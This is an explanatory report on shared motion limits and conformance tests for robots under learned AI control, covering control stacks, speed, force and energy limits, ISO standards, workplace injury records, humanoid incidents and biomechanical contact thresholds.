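# Shared Safety Limits and Tests for the Motion of AI-Controlled Robots

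## What is a motion limit, and what would sharing one involve?

A motion limit is a bound on how a robot may move: where its arm may reach, how fast it may travel, how quickly it may speed up, how hard it may push, or how much energy it may carry into contact. Robot makers have built such limits into their machines for decades. The limits matter more now because of embodied AI, meaning AI that acts on the physical world through a robot's body. In such a robot, a learned controller, which is a trained model that outputs motions or motor commands, determines what the arm does next, and no engineer has specified those motions in advance. A limit enforced at a level below the model applies whatever the model outputs.

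### From a request to a motor

Suppose someone asks a robot arm to hand them a cup. A vision-language-action model (VLA), a common kind of learned controller, takes in the request and camera images and outputs numbers, nearly always positions. In the systems that Zhang and Deng (2026) survey in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, the model outputs target positions for the joints or the hand 5 to 50 times a second (5–50 Hz). Hand-tuned software then turns each position into a force, but the model's output does not specify how.

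One pass through a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, which is often too slow to supply targets one at a time. Designers therefore have the model predict a "chunk" of targets covering half a second to two seconds, and the arm carries out one chunk while the model computes the next. Some also split the model in two. Helix, a controller from the humanoid maker Figure, runs a large model at 7–9 Hz above a small one at 200 Hz, according to *Leap-VLA* (2026). Chunking delays the robot's response to new camera images. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark that varies the robot's set-up, includes a model that supplies an action every 50 milliseconds but runs only once every 400. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 40 centimetres between runs, and camera images taken during that movement cannot alter it.

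The motion planner comes next. In a conventional robot it works out a path around obstacles, but under a learned controller it may only fill the gaps between targets. In the experiments in *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026), the model produced 25 targets a second for a small industrial arm designed to receive 125, so the software divided each 40-millisecond interval into five even steps.

The joint controller then compares the target with the measured position, up to 1,000 times a second (1 kHz), and computes a torque, or turning force:

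torque = k₁ × (position error) + k₂ × (speed error)

where k₁ and k₂ are fixed numbers. The motor drive, running faster still, converts that torque into electric current. Now put a child's hand between the arm and the cup. The target has not moved, so the position error grows and the torque grows with it. The joint controller, as Zhang and Deng put it, pushes "until something yields or a limit trips".

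An actuator is a motor or other device that moves part of the robot. The actuator boundary is the last point where a command can be checked before it reaches the motor. In the cup example, this point is between the joint controller and the motor drive. Checks there can run fast. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* describes a research arm that accepts commands from an outside computer at 1 kHz. If the hand moves at one metre per second, a check on every command would run once for each millimetre it travels.

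Learned software can run almost as low in the control stack. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a neural network that outputs actuator commands at 1 kHz and replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code for whole-body control. When a network runs that low, there is little hand-written code left above the boundary to put a limit in.

### The kinds of motion limit

Most kinds of limit have a household counterpart. The table's figures for the FR3, a research arm with seven joints, come from Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits*. The other entries come from the *Safety Functions Table* for arms made by Universal Robots, a large Danish manufacturer.

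| Kind of limit | What it bounds | Everyday counterpart | On a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Where a joint or the hand may be | A chain on a front door | Universal Robots: an upper and a lower angle for each joint |
| Speed | How fast it may move | The governor on a hire scooter | FR3: 3.0 m/s at the hand |
| Acceleration | How quickly its speed may change | A lift that starts gently enough for nobody to stagger | FR3: 9.0 m/s² at the hand |
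| Torque or force | How hard it may twist or push | A lift door that stops pushing when it meets an arm | FR3: 87 newton-metres at each of the first four joints |
| Energy | How much it may deliver on impact | Slowing down because the shopping trolley is full | Universal Robots: limits on momentum and power |

A mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy ½*mv*², so doubling the speed quadruples the energy. Robot makers tend to limit a related quantity that is easier to monitor. Hyundai Robotics' *Safety Function Manual for Collaborative Robot*, for instance, presents limiting momentum (*mv*) as the way to control the energy and impact load of a collision with a person.

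The limits also depend on one another. A force limit works by stopping the arm, but a fast arm keeps pressing while it comes to a stop. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, therefore advises that force monitoring normally needs safe speed monitoring alongside it. A limit on stopping time also restricts speed. Universal Robots' *Robot Limits* gives the example of a 300-millisecond setting, which holds the arm to speeds from which it can stop within that time.

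Robot makers do not all offer the same limits. Universal Robots lists no acceleration limit among its safety functions, while Franka Robotics requires every command to stay within limits on acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

### From a number to a guarantee

Engineers want a motion limit to be an invariant, a condition that must hold at every moment, whatever the controller commands. Writing a number in a settings file does not by itself enforce the limit. If the invariant is "The hand never moves faster than 250 millimetres per second", then moving at 300 for ten milliseconds violates it, however low the average speed.

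Enforcement is the hardware or software that keeps the invariant true when a command would break it, and designs respond to such commands differently. In ROS, a widely used open-source robot software framework, a limiter can run after the controller and overwrite any command that is out of bounds; ROS's *joint_limits_interface Documentation* describes one. Franka Robotics' arms abort the motion, while Universal Robots' arms slow down or stop, depending on the limit. The person waiting for the cup would notice the difference, because the arm keeps coming if its command is trimmed but stays where it is, perhaps against their wrist, if the motion is aborted.

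Some limits are enforced by a safety function, which is a control function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. The maker therefore builds it to a stated reliability, graded by performance level (PL, from a to e, with e the highest) or safety integrity level (SIL). Universal Robots rates its safety functions at PL d, each with a probability of dangerous failure below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or roughly one failure in 5.6 million hours. The ROS component that runs a robot's controllers, ros2_control, can also limit position, speed and effort, but one line in a configuration file turns those limits off for a joint. The same numerical limit could therefore deserve much more trust in a Universal Robots safety function than in ros2_control.

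A single behaviour can be only partly safety-rated. When a Universal Robots arm exceeds its force limit, it stops and then backs away a little. The stop is part of the safety function, but the ordinary controller handles the backing away, which has no safety rating even though it might matter more to a trapped person.

The safe state is the condition that enforcement puts the robot in when it reaches a limit or a fault appears. For a Universal Robots arm, it is a stop with the drive power off. A walking humanoid would fall over if its power were cut. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety system built at Siemens around a Unitree G1 humanoid. Its safe state is standing still and balanced, which requires the robot's own balancing software to keep working. Established methods were enough to rate the conventional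 equipment around the robot, but not the robot's own reaction to a stop command.

### Four things that makers could share

The term "common limits" covers four different things that makers could share: the numerical limit, the method for deriving it, the evidence that a robot enforces it, and the test.

The simplest arrangement is to share a number, as Universal Robots and Hyundai Robotics already do. Both limit speed to 250 millimetres per second while a person is teaching the arm by hand. A common figure makes sense because the situation is much the same on any arm, with someone standing within reach who needs time to get clear. The two products still differ. On a Universal Robots arm, the operator can raise the speed with a slider, and the limit returns to 250 when the operator next presses the enabling switch, a grip that permits motion only while someone holds it halfway in.

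A shared method yields different numbers for different machines. As a joint nears the end of its range it must be moving slowly enough to stop in time, and Franka Robotics computes the permitted speed from the ordinary physics of braking:

permitted speed = √(2 × braking rate × distance left) − a fixed margin

A separate speed cap applies far from the end of a joint's range. Half a radian (about 29 degrees) from the upper end, the formula allows the FR3's first joint about 1.8 radians per second and its second joint about 1.4, because the two joints have different braking rates and margins. A standard that applied the lower speed to both joints would make the first needlessly slow, while applying the higher speed to both would let the second overrun.

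An evidence pack would contain the configuration, logs and results a third party needs to check an enforcement claim or rerun the tests behind it. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues for gathering evidence at the boundary between the model's computation and physical execution, and for reporting task success together with how often the motors hit their limits and how often the safety filter stepped in. Low counts prove little on their own, since a filter may seldom step in because the model rarely commands unsafe motion or because the filter is missing violations.

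A conformance test establishes whether a product meets a written specification, and a test harness is the equipment, software and procedure used to run the same test on different products. Robots with different limits can still take the same test and be judged by the same criteria. For example, Franka Robotics publishes a hand speed limit of 3.0 metres per second for the FR3 and 1.7 for its predecessor, the FER. A laboratory could command each arm to move 10% faster than its own declared limit, which would be 3.3 metres per second for the FR3 and 1.87 for the FER. It would track the hand with an external instrument and record whether the speed ever passed the limit and how long the arm took to reach its safe state.

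Sharing a motion limit involves agreeing on the test as well as the number. Two laboratories may agree on a limit of 250 millimetres per second and still disagree about whether a robot meets it. Universal Robots, for example, states a tolerance of 50 millimetres per second for its tool speed limit. Two laboratories could measure the same arm at 280 millimetres per second, and the one that allowed for the tolerance would pass it while the one that ignored the tolerance would fail it.

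### Standards and laws

The usual way to share any of these is through a technical standard. *Consumers and Standards*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a standard, in essence, as a document that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, settled by expert consensus and approved by a recognised body. A standard may contain limiting values, but it may also consist only of a test method, so experts can agree on a test before they agree on a limiting value.

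ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, and each chooses which of ISO's more than 250 technical committees to take part in. Its sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical matters. The experts on an ISO committee may come from manufacturers, governments, trade unions, consumer groups or universities. Consensus means that no important party keeps up its opposition on a point of substance; it does not require unanimity. This process produced ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots.

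An international standard takes about three years on average to develop, and ISO members review each one at least every five years. By comparison, Figure released its Helix 02 model a year after the first Helix. A standard that described a particular kind of model would probably be out of date by the time it was published, which is one argument for writing standards about the robot's motion instead.

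Following a standard is voluntary, but a legislature or regulator can make a standard binding, or close to it, by referring to it in a law. This applies only where the law does. The law can name a particular edition or whichever edition is the latest. It can also refer to an official list of standards and presume that a product meeting a listed standard complies with the law.

### Why learned controllers sharpen the question

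An engineer who programs a factory arm to weld a car door knows every path the arm will take. A safety assessor can check those paths, find the worst case and place a fence to protect people from it. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) contrasts such robots with newer systems, which adapt to changing conditions as they work. *Rethinking robotic safety* (Sharif, 2026) goes further and calls existing standards inadequate, because much safety practice still assumes predictable paths with a documentable worst case. Sharif co-runs a robot-safety company and so has a commercial interest in this claim, but simple arithmetic supports it. If each of seven joints could take only 100 positions, a single target would have 100⁷, or a hundred trillion, possible values, and a one-second chunk at 50 Hz contains fifty targets. Nobody can list all the possible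 sequences in advance, and testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

A motion limit does not require a list of every dangerous action, and a command can be checked against it without knowing why the model produced that command. This is its main advantage against what Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, call behavioural hazards, in which every component works and the robot's own decision causes the harm. They treat behavioural safety as an addition to the older concerns with failing parts and dangerous contact, and the physical layer of the machine as the last line of defence. But because the check ignores the purpose of a command, an arm that stays within every limit can still tip a cup of boiling water into someone's lap.

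There are already many calls for shared safety infrastructure. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), for example, asks for shared test suites, certification procedures and incident reporting. These calls don't specify which of the four things such different robots could have in common. A tabletop arm and a walking humanoid differ in weight, reach and what it takes to make them safe. Can common limits, evidence that anyone can reproduce, and shared tests still become an accepted norm for robots under learned control?

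## Which robot injuries could motion limits prevent?

Shared motion limits are worth having only if they would prevent or reduce the severity of injuries that robots cause. Four studies of workplace records show how robots have hurt people so far. The robots in these studies were mostly conventional industrial robots repeating programmed movements, and many of the victims were close to the robot to fix, adjust or clear something.

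### Who gets hurt, and how

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and found 41 deaths in 26 years. Of these, 32 occurred in manufacturing and 34 involved stationary robots. In at least 32 cases, the robot hit or crushed the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance. The specific task is known for 17 of them, 12 of whom were unjamming the machine, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The true figures may be higher, because many of the descriptions are short and Layne thinks the keyword search missed some deaths.

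*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in severe injury reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which mostly resulted in finger amputations or fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mainly resulted in leg and foot fractures.

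South Korea's records are larger. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) classified 369 accidents there from 2009 to 2019. In 52% the robot caught or crushed part of the worker's body, and another 36% were collisions. Maintenance accounted for 43% of the accidents. Another 46% happened while the robot was operating, but typically during an irregular task, such as removing debris without stopping the machine properly. Hands and fingers were injured most often (31%), followed by the head and face (24%).

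Motion limits are relevant to a larger share of robot-related deaths than of ordinary injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than medical care and a week off work. Objects or equipment struck, caught or compressed the worker in 445 claims (41%), and some of those may have involved a dropped part rather than a moving robot. Overexertion and similar strains made up 21% of the claims, and falls, slips and trips 11%. In at least 202 claims, the robot had no power. By contrast, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim in at least 78% of the deaths Layne studied.

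Ohio's yearly claims fell by about half over the period, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that robot safety standards may have contributed. The evidence for this is weak because they had no reliable employee counts for calculating injury rates, and most very large employers insure themselves and so do not appear in the data.

### What a limit would have changed

The table sorts the main injury mechanisms by what a speed, force or position limit would probably have done. The last column is inferred from each mechanism.

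| Mechanism | How common | Likely effect of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Robot traps a person or body part | 25 of 41 US deaths; 52% of Korean accidents | A position limit prevents it where the robot has no need to go; a force limit softens it elsewhere |
| Moving robot hits a person | 36% of Korean accidents | A speed limit prevents some by giving time to get clear, and softens the rest |
| Mobile robot or vehicle hits a pedestrian | 4 of 41 US deaths | A speed limit prevents some and softens others, but the machine's weight remains |
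| A part or tool flies off | 3% of Korean accidents | Little, though a slower arm throws things less far |
| Person strains a muscle or falls | 31% of Ohio claims | None in most cases |

OSHA's *Robotics* page summarises a 1984 case in which a worker went inside a robot's working range to do maintenance, and the back of the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole. A position limit could have stopped the robot a body's width short of the pole, but it would have had to cover the whole machine, because a limit on the hand alone would have left the rear free to swing.

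A speed limit might have prevented the 2018 death described in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, but a position limit would not have. A 63-year-old worker had adjusted a sensor in a robot cell and asked the operator to restart the equipment so that he could check the repair. He watched two cycles, then stepped into one robot's area during the third. The robot came down on his head and pushed it onto a jig, a fixture that holds parts, and a probe on the jig pierced his skull. The robot had to reach that spot to do its job, so a position limit could not have kept it away. A lower speed might have given him time to move, since an arm half a metre away arrives in a quarter of a second at 2 metres per second but takes two seconds at 0.25 metres per second. A force limit is less certain to have helped, because a probe concentrates even a modest force on a very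 small area.

For conventional robots, Layne advises keeping people out of the guarded area and, during non-routine work, shutting off the power and locking it off. These measures would prevent more of these deaths than any motion limit. But a technician has to watch the robot move to see whether a repair worked, and a low speed limit suits that situation.

The limit must also be active at the right moment. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, which is based on an OSHA report, describes a 2019 injury to a worker who was troubleshooting a laser. He entered a machine and closed its interlocked door behind him. An interlock lets the machine run only when the door is shut, on the assumption that nobody is inside. If a speed limit had depended on the same door, closing it would have lifted the limit too. Only a limit that applied all the time would have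 protected him, but a factory that accepted one would lose much of the speed it gained by fencing the robot off.

Motion limits would do little to prevent some injuries caused by moving robots. Suresh and colleagues describe a worker who reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand. The vehicle's weight, which is the same at any speed, caused the injury. Motion limits might not prevent finger amputations either. If the gripper pinches the finger, a force limit will help only if it applies to the gripper's own motor, not just the arm's joints.

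The records often lack the detail needed to sort injuries this way. The Ohio descriptions are one to three sentences long. In 55% of claims, the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in a third, they could not tell whether it had power. The records also omit the robot's speed and force at contact and the limits in effect at the time, which are needed to work out how many injuries a given limit would have prevented. Sanders and colleagues ask for more structured and detailed reports, and CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, on fatality investigations, points to the lack of a standard classification for robot injuries.

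The data also stop in 2022 at the latest. A robot crushes a hand in the same way whether a programmer or a neural network chose the motion, so the injury mechanisms should also apply to learned controllers. Their proportions may differ, because people mostly come near a factory robot when something has gone wrong, whereas a robot in a shop or a home would have untrained people around it all day.

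### Incidents with newer robots

There is no comparable body of data for humanoids. The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly news reports, which are more reliable about whether contact took place than about why.

The clearest case comes from an amusement park in Xinjiang, in north-west China. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), an article in The Asia Business Daily, reports that a humanoid performing martial arts there kicked a kindergarten boy in the abdomen when he leaned in close during a spinning kick. A video shows the kick, and Chinese media identified the robot as a Unitree G1. The boy crouched in pain but reportedly escaped serious injury. Lim gives the force of a G1 kick as about 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a 10-kilogram object, but 100 newtons is roughly what such an object weighs at rest. The peak force of a kick depends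 on how abruptly the foot stops, so the figure is a poor guide to the danger.

*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended", which would mean the kick was not a malfunction. Lim describes such shows as programmed routines, so the incident is weak evidence about robots that choose their own actions. A speed limit low enough to make the kick harmless would also have made the martial arts show impossible. Keeping the child out of reach, or stopping the robot as he approached, would have prevented the injury. Lim also reports that a G1 hurt a child in March when it swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi Province.

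In September 2026 an engineer in China narrowly escaped serious injury from a Unitree robot's kicks during a test, according to iefimerida.gr's *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (2026). The Greek outlet's headline describes the robot as out of control, but that does not establish what caused the kicks. Limiting how far the legs could swing during testing might have helped if the software was at fault, but would have helped less if the engineer was just standing too close.

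KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that a woman is suing Starship Technologies, alleging that one of its delivery robots knocked her down in 2023 while she was working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University. *Lawsuit says Arizona University Employee Struck, Hurt by Food Delivery Robot* (2026) cites a university police report that gives her age as 73. The police report was made outside the lawsuit, but the claim that the robot caused her injuries remains an allegation. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, adds that a New Jersey man plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company, alleging that a robot struck him while he was on his bicycle.

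Unlike bolted-down arms, humanoids also pose a hazard by falling over. Unitree's H2-X stumbled in a kung fu demonstration in Hangzhou in October 2026 and lost part of a leg after a failed side flip, as Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reported. A 50-kilogram robot walking at one metre per second carries 25 joules of kinetic energy, but if it topples and its centre of mass drops 80 centimetres, it releases about 390 joules. Gravity supplies the energy released in a fall, so a walking speed limit does not reduce it. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, names fault-tolerant control as a way to handle hardware failures and falls.

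Few people have worked beside a humanoid robot, so the small number of reported injuries is weak evidence that humanoids are safe. In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work safely close to people, which Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) called a milestone for the industry.

### Harm within every limit

A robot can stay within every motion limit and still hurt someone, for example by tipping a cup of boiling water into their lap. Some of these behavioural hazards are harder to prevent with limits than others.

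Spilling is the easiest hazard to address with motion limits. When a robot speeds up while holding a mug level, the surface of the liquid tilts, with a slope equal to the robot's acceleration divided by gravitational acceleration. Franka Robotics permits 9.0 m/s² at the hand of its FR3 arm, which would tilt the surface by about 43 degrees. A mug eight centimetres wide, filled to one centimetre below the rim, spills once the acceleration passes about 2.5 m/s², even if the liquid does not slosh. The arm could therefore spill hot coffee on someone at less than a third of its permitted acceleration. A stricter limit would prevent this kind of spill, but the robot would need a way to distinguish a full mug from a box of screws.

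A stricter speed or force limit is not enough to make a robot holding a knife safe. Pressure is force divided by area, so the same push produces a thousand times as much pressure on a tip of 0.1 square millimetres as on a fingertip-sized patch of one square centimetre. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes German Aerospace Center collision tests with a KUKA lightweight arm, including some with sharp tools such as a screwdriver, knife or needle. The test materials included lamb tissue and artificial skin. With collision detection switched off, the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue. Moving slowly gives a person time to pull away, but a robot that hands over a knife blade-first can cut them at almost any useful speed. A limit that keeps the point directed away from people would help, but enforcing it requires knowing that the object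 is a knife, which way it points and where the people are.

Motion limits cannot prevent a robot from delivering the wrong medicine. If two bottles stand side by side on a shelf, the robot's motion is almost the same whichever one it delivers. A check at the actuator boundary uses joint angles, speeds and torques, none of which identifies the drug.

### Do perception and planning errors matter more?

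Harms like these support an objection to the whole approach, which is that the dangerous mistakes happen in what the robot perceives and decides, well before any command reaches a motor. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), written by the founder of a company called STATE16, makes a version of this argument. It defines a silent failure as one in which a robot acts with high apparent confidence on a wrong or incomplete picture of the world. Nothing crashes, and the lower-level controllers may accept each command.

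Or's example is a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 metres per second. The distance it needs is

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking rate) + safety margin

With a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres of clear floor to stop. If a pallet blocks its view and it can confirm only 0.8 metres, it should slow down or stop. But if its map is out of date and shows an open aisle, a low-level controller that relies on the map will accept the command. Or therefore wants a separate check on whether the robot's information about its surroundings is reliable enough for the proposed action. A cautious version would approve an action only if it were safe in every situation consistent with the evidence.

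A limit reduces the severity of an accident whatever caused it. Suppose the same robot notices a person only when they are half a metre away. At 1.2 metres per second, it covers 0.3 metres before the brakes act and is still moving at about 0.9 metres per second when it hits them. With a speed limit of 0.6 metres per second, it stops in 0.26 metres, before reaching them. If it fails to notice the person at all, it hits them at half the speed and with a quarter of the energy. The limit helps in both cases without correcting the perception error. The industrial record supports this, since a conventional robot usually cannot recognise a person in its path, and a slower or weaker one would still have done less damage.

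This reply holds for collisions, where harm grows with speed and force, but not for delivering the wrong medicine, which does as much harm when the robot moves slowly. Or's objection also applies to some motion limits. A minimum distance from people, or a forbidden zone marked on a map, depends on the robot's estimates of where people are and where it is. If either estimate is wrong, the robot can break the limit while its own checks show that it has complied. An outdated map cannot affect limits on joint speed or motor torque, because the robot measures both with internal sensors.

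## Which limits could be the same for every robot?

A cap on joint speed or motor torque holds even when the robot has misread its surroundings, but somebody still has to choose the value. Shared limits could be based on how hard any machine may press on the human body. They could also set one maximum weight, speed and force for every robot of a given class. Or makers could keep their own values and agree only on what a robot must do when it reaches one.

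### How hard a robot may press on a person

The best-known contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. One arrangement it covers, power and force limiting, lets a moving robot touch a worker as long as the contact stays below the limits for that part of the body. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) reproduces the table of limits, which has a pressure limit for each of 29 points on the body and a force limit for each of 12 regions. A contact fails if it exceeds either limit. The pressure limits protect against edges and corners. A broad or padded surface produces little pressure, so the force limits are needed to protect deeper tissue and keep the robot from knocking the person over.

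The force limits depend on whether the person can move away. If a robot presses someone's chest against a wall, the limit is 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms. If it bumps the chest and the person can recoil, the limit doubles to 280 newtons. The limit also doubles for most other parts of the body, but not for the face (65 newtons) or the skull (130 newtons). DGUV wants designers to keep heads out of the robot's reach.

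The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz with 100 volunteers. A device pressed a small metal block into each point on the body until the volunteer signalled that the pressure had become painful. The limit for each point is the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the volunteers had already felt pain at that pressure or a lower one. The force limits mark the start of slight injury instead of pain. DGUV's research institute reviewed 180 publications and took thresholds for injuries milder than grade 1, or "minor", on the Abbreviated Injury Scale used in accident medicine. The doubling for free impacts comes from two older papers, which reported factors of at least two.

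Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) call most of these limits preliminary in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, because nobody had verified the published data behind them. They ran their own tests on 112 people at 28 of the 29 points. Their doctors ruled out the neck muscle because it lies too close to important nerves. For pinching, an operator turned a crank that pushed a block into the body at a millimetre per second, and the volunteer held a switch that released it. For impacts, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms struck the same spot repeatedly, 0.05 metres per second faster each time (0.01 for the head), until the volunteer reported pain. Sleep masks and headphones kept people from tensing before the blow.

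Men and women had different thresholds in some body regions, so a single limit for a mixed workforce depends on the proportion of men and women and on what share of people it should protect. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), the German institute that ran the tests, then calculated new limits for all 29 points. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the purpose of the latest version is to put verified limits into ISO 10218-2, the part of the industrial robot standard that covers complete installations. However, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) write in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the 2025 edition took over the ISO/TS 15066 limits unchanged. If they are right, the industry is still using the provisional numbers.

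More experiments have not settled the matter. Park, Han and colleagues tested 90 Korean men at 15 points on the body (*Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, 2019), and Han, Park and colleagues tested 40 men at 29 points (*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, 2022). *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) adds impact tests on 37 people and reports that findings vary considerably between studies because each used different contact conditions.

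The size of the block is one such condition. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed three square metal blocks, 7, 14 and 24 millimetres wide, against the arms of 11 men. The 14-millimetre block gave the highest pain threshold at all six places they tested. Just above the elbow, for example, pain began on average at 20 newtons with the smallest block, 64 newtons with the middle one and 32 newtons with the largest. The Mainz team and Behrens and colleagues used the 14-millimetre block, so limits derived from it may be too high for contacts of other sizes. The sample was small, but each man tried all three blocks, so differences between people cannot explain the pattern.

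If a limit is set somewhat too high, people will probably feel pain before they are injured. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier work in which injury began at about three times the force that caused slight pain.

These studies tested only adults, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers only workplaces that exclude the public and where the people near the robot are working adults. Older people tend to feel pain at lower pressures, and nobody has done these pressure tests on small children. The limits don't cover children like the boy whom a humanoid robot kicked in Xinjiang. A robot for homes or shops would need its own table of limits, and someone would have to estimate the values for children.

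### From a force to a speed

A force limit is awkward to apply directly, because the force of a blow depends on what the robot hits. Designers therefore convert it into a speed that the robot must not exceed before contact. The conversion treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, the spring being the springiness of the flesh. When they meet, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. By then it has absorbed ½μ*v*² of energy, where *v* is the robot's speed on arrival and μ, the reduced mass, combines the two masses:

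1/μ = 1/(mass of the body part) + 1/(effective mass of the robot)

A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* holds *F*²/2*k* of energy. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within *F*:

*v* = *F* / √(μ*k*)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the inputs for calculating a robot's permitted speed. The specification gives the chest a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre, and a mass of 40 kilograms. The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts, plus the full mass of its load. An arm with 30 kilograms of moving parts and a 5-kilogram load has an effective mass of 20 kilograms. The reduced mass of the arm and chest is then 13.3 kilograms, and with a force limit of 280 newtons the permitted speed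 is 280 / √(13.3 × 25,000), or about 0.49 metres per second. For an effective mass of 70 kilograms, closer to a whole humanoid's, the reduced mass is 25.5 kilograms and the permitted speed falls to about 0.35 metres per second.

The formula assumes that the body part can recoil, but a hand trapped against a surface cannot. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification lowers the force limit for this case but leaves the formula unchanged. They propose treating a trapped body part as if it had infinite mass, which makes μ equal to the robot's effective mass. The table uses the ordinary formula for free impacts and their version for trapped body parts.

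| Body part | Force limit, trapped / free (N) | 20 kg robot, free (m/s) | 70 kg robot, free (m/s) | 20 kg robot, trapped (m/s) | 70 kg robot, trapped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 140 / 280 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Chest | 140 / 280 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Lower leg | 130 / 260 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Face | 65 / 65 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

A robot of either weight may hit a hand at 1.3 metres per second if nothing is behind the hand. If the hand is trapped, the specification's method gives a limit of 0.67 metres per second for a 20-kilogram robot, six times the 0.11 given by the infinite-mass version. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the official method may underestimate the risk in this case. This gap is serious because hands and fingers were the most frequently injured body parts in the Korean accident records, and DGUV expects trapped hands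 and forearms to determine the settings in most installations.

A single speed limit could cover free impacts for every robot. As a robot gets heavier, μ approaches the mass of the body part, so the permitted speed levels off at 0.28 metres per second for the chest and 0.11 for the face. A robot of any weight that never exceeded 0.11 metres per second would stay within every force limit for free impacts, but it would take at least nine seconds to move a cup one metre. For trapped body parts, the permitted speed keeps falling towards zero as the robot gets heavier, so no single limit would work for every robot.

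The familiar speed limit of 250 millimetres per second is too high to use for every robot. For a 20-kilogram robot, it is about twice the speed permitted for contact with a trapped hand or an unprotected face.

A shared formula can allow higher speeds than a single shared limit, but it requires detailed information about the situation. Zanella and colleagues worked out limits for the Panda, a light research arm from Franka Robotics, with nothing in its grip. If the robot cannot detect which part of a person it might hit, the limit has to be the one for the face, which is 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if the robot might also trap the person. If it can detect that only a torso is in the way and that the person can recoil, it may move at 1.5 to 1.8 metres per second on average. That information comes from cameras and software that recognises bodies, so Or's objection that a robot may act confidently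 on a wrong picture of the world applies here too. A maker who does not want safety to depend on perception has to accept the lower limit.

Other inputs change with the job. When pressure is the limiting factor, the permitted force is the permitted pressure times the contact area, so a gripper with twice the contact area may travel twice as fast, and each new gripper needs a new calculation. The effective mass also varies, because an arm is harder to push back in some poses and directions than in others. Zanella and colleagues found that the rule of half the moving mass plus load usually overstates this mass, which makes the calculated speed lower than necessary. In some poses the rule understates the mass, and the calculated speed is too high.

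The model also leaves out the motor, so its robot coasts into the person. A joint controller like the one in the example of the child's hand instead pushes harder the longer something blocks it. A speed limit from this formula addresses the initial impact, but the push that follows also requires a limit on force or torque.

### One ceiling for a whole class of robots

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the part of the standard that covers the robot itself, contains three numbers that apply without any calculation. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, set them out. A robot belongs to Class I if

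- its moving parts weigh 10 kilograms or less,
- its tool can travel no faster than 250 millimetres per second, and
- it can push with no more than 50 newtons, which the maker must establish by a test that the standard prescribes.

Every other industrial robot is Class II.

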